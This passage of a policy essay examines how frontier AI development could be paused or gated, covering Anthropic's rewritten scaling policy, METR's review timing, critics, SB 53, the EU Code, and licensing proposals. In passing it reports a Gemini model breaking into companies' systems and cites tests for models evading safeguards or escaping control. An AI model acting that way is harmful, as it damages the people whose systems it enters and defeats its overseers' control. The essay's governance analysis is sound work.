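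An outside authority loses nothing when a company stops, and it can stop the company's rivals too. But it is slower than the company and has less information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute doubles in 16 weeks. At the faster pace METR measured inside Anthropic, it grows 3.6-fold in that time, which would use up almost all of a fourfold safety margin.

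Placing evaluators inside the company would shorten this delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, evaluators can only report problems unless someone also gives them the power to act on them.

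Different people can hold the power to stop a run and the power to restart it. A sensible arrangement would let senior safety staff halt a run immediately and require someone outside management to agree before it resumes. A mistaken halt would then delay the run by a few days, and two separate groups would have to be wrong before a run restarted when it shouldn't.

### How Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

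Anthropic's early policies committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if safeguards fell behind. The first version had an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also press the US government to regulate.

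Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the implied pause. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as keeping central records of all its critical development work. The company grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic explained that under its old plan, when a model crossed a threshold, the company would adopt safeguards and use the evidence to convince governments and competitors to do the same. In practice, the evidence was too ambiguous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure the biological risk, but stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments were also prioritizing economic growth and competition over safety.

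The later safeguards were also a problem. RAND had concluded that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on the incentives inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he didn't think the company had made an unreasonable decision. He also expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. A company that paused alone then would look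 alarmist and might help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He thought a pause could still be right in some future situations, but he couldn't describe them precisely enough to commit to pausing.

Karnofsky's point about pressure applies to every gate. The more a company loses by admitting that a model is over a threshold, the more it will want to conclude otherwise. One remedy is to remove the penalty. Another is to let someone else judge the evidence, which the new policy requires only in narrow circumstances.

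GovAI's Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think the change makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a pause would have drawn much more public attention than a report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for models above a certain capability. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

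### Promises that depend on competitors

Under the old exception, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is similar.

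Anthropic's promise to delay work when it is clearly ahead is hard to trigger after a jump, because the promise applies only past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, but at the end of November Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had said the threshold was met. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also thought it had been crossed.

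The other condition, clear evidence that no competitor is close, seems impossible to meet. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors also keep their best internal models secret, so a company that has just made a jump can't know whether a rival has too. Karnofsky expected these promises to do little good or harm, for much the same reason. Such a promise would bind more often if an outside body with access to every company's internal results decided when the conditions were met.

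### The critics and the six-week delay

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

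Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, also says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. According to Mint, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that a "virtuous cycle", in which each Claude model helps to build the next, could give it a competitive advantage.

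The critics are right that Anthropic dropped an important commitment. The word "quietly" is less fair to the February rewrite, because the company announced it and explained it at length. It better fits some smaller changes, such as the one Anthropic made to its security standard a week before it released Claude Opus 4. The statement criticises the company's conduct and offers no new evidence about how dangerous its models are.

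The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's strategy in general terms. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but conceded that being ahead speeds up the field. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but said the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

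In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment first, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

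This is a real gate before a training run, and a costly one. But Anthropic's policy does not automatically block training, so its leaders chose to delay and will also decide when to start. The delay may also gain less time than it appears to. If all progress stopped, six weeks would be worth a factor of 1.3 in effective compute at ninefold annual growth, or 1.6 at the pace METR measured, but Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

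### What outside arrangements can stop

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is based on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. Companies must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law therefore covers internal models, but it gives no official the power to block one.

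Such a law can still speed up disclosure. Google reported in September 2026, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. But companies can treat the reports as a formality. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually works from.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their riskiest models by the time they put it on the market. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also assess risks during development, but a model that never goes on the European market can fall outside these duties. A company needs no approval to release a model, but the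 European Commission can later use the Act to make the company restrict or withdraw it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot force a company to stop. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. At the pace METR measured inside Anthropic, that is long enough to use up a fourfold safety margin. The auditors could examine internal models if the standards require it.

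Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies share models for review up to 30 days before release. Business Standard reports that the review would be voluntary at first and might become mandatory. It would cover hacking, biological threats and attempts by models to get around their safeguards, with new tests every quarter. New tests are a good way to deal with saturation, but by the time of the review, companies would already have been using the model internally for weeks or months.

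A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would go further in one respect by letting the government block a model if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This is close to the permissive rule for deciding under doubt, with a high bar for stopping work. Evidence is usually ambiguous after a capability jump, so the government would tend to lose in court when a halt might be most useful. The bill would also have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change.

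In his November essay, Amodei asks for much stronger powers. He wants testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could use a defined administrative process to block releases, internal use and training. Lifland supports this power but expects its judgments to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

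| | Does it reach internal models? | Approval or disclosure? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Disclosure | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days |
| EU Code and AI Act (in force) | Partly, if the model is meant for the market | Disclosure, with power to withdraw a model later | Report by release; updates every six months |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Possibly, through audits | Neither; internal controls and audits | First deadlines after three and four months |
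| Hassabis's proposal | No | Voluntary review | Up to 30 days before release |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Only if officials learn of the danger in time | Court order to block | As long as the case takes |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes, including training | Power to block | Risk assessment before training or internal use |

At the pace METR measured, effective compute grows 2.8-fold in three months and 8-fold in six. Quarterly summaries are frequent enough to reveal a steady acceleration, but capabilities could jump between summaries, and a company could put the new model to work on AI research before the next summary was due. No arrangement in force would let an American official stop that. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, because they act so slowly.

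### Licensing before training

A licence makes stopping the default, because the developer can't proceed until a regulator agrees. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* sets out a yearly licensing schedule. Before a large training run, each company registers a plan that describes how it expects the model to behave and what would lead the company to halt training. On 1 January, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run. It treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, tests them for six months, and approves the sale of those that pass on 31 December. Safety researchers then study the approved models for a year. If no model passes, the limit stays the same.

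The schedule removes much of the reason to race, since a company that finishes in February gains nothing over one that finishes in June. It also solves the problem of one company stopping while its competitors continue, at least among companies that want to sell in the regulated market.

The design is weaker against a sudden jump. It depends on progress being smooth enough for tests built for one generation of models to work on the next, and it limits computation but not algorithms. Suppose the regulator lets training runs grow threefold each year while algorithms also become three times as efficient. Each generation is then a ninefold step in effective compute. By the earlier formula for models that arrive in steps, the first model to trigger an alert would be past a fourfold safety margin in 37% of cases (1 − log 4/log 9). To keep each step within the margin, the regulator would have to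 limit the growth of training runs to a third each year. If algorithms became 27 times more efficient in a year, as in the earlier example of doubled progress, even freezing the size of training runs would not be enough.

The proposal acknowledges that leaps in algorithms, longer running time and dangerous behaviour during training are problems. It has two further gaps. First, a company needs approval only to sell a new model, so it could use the model for AI research during the six months of testing unless the regulator also forbade that. Second, the regulator stops overseeing models of a given size after two or three generations. Algorithms improve threefold a year, so by then a developer could train a model of that size with at least nine times the effective compute of the one the regulator originally tested.

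A regulator could fix the first gap by licensing internal use, and the second by basing the exemption on tested abilities instead of size. Both fixes would require more expertise than counting chips. One commenter on the proposal feared that a regulator would stop approving anything once models became dangerous enough.

Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow the feedback loop even if nobody detected a jump or agreed on a test result, though it could not prevent a discovery that needs little computation. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China, because making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

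### Preparing for models that get through

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on what happens outside the companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform.

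On this view, a sudden jump in a model's test scores need not change the world equally suddenly, and society can use the time in between to prepare. Hospitals can install security updates faster, for example, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen what their customers buy. Unlike gates, these defences work against a model that a company tested badly, a stolen model, or one from a developer that never agreed to any rules, and nobody has to detect the jump first.

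The argument is weakest where users adopt a new ability quickly. Attackers can try a better hacking model without anyone's approval, so defenders may have only days. An AI company can likewise start using a new model for its own research within hours, and resilience elsewhere doesn't slow that down. Some defences also require the new model. Anthropic initially released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which gave them time to find and fix flaws in their software. They could not have done this as well without the model.
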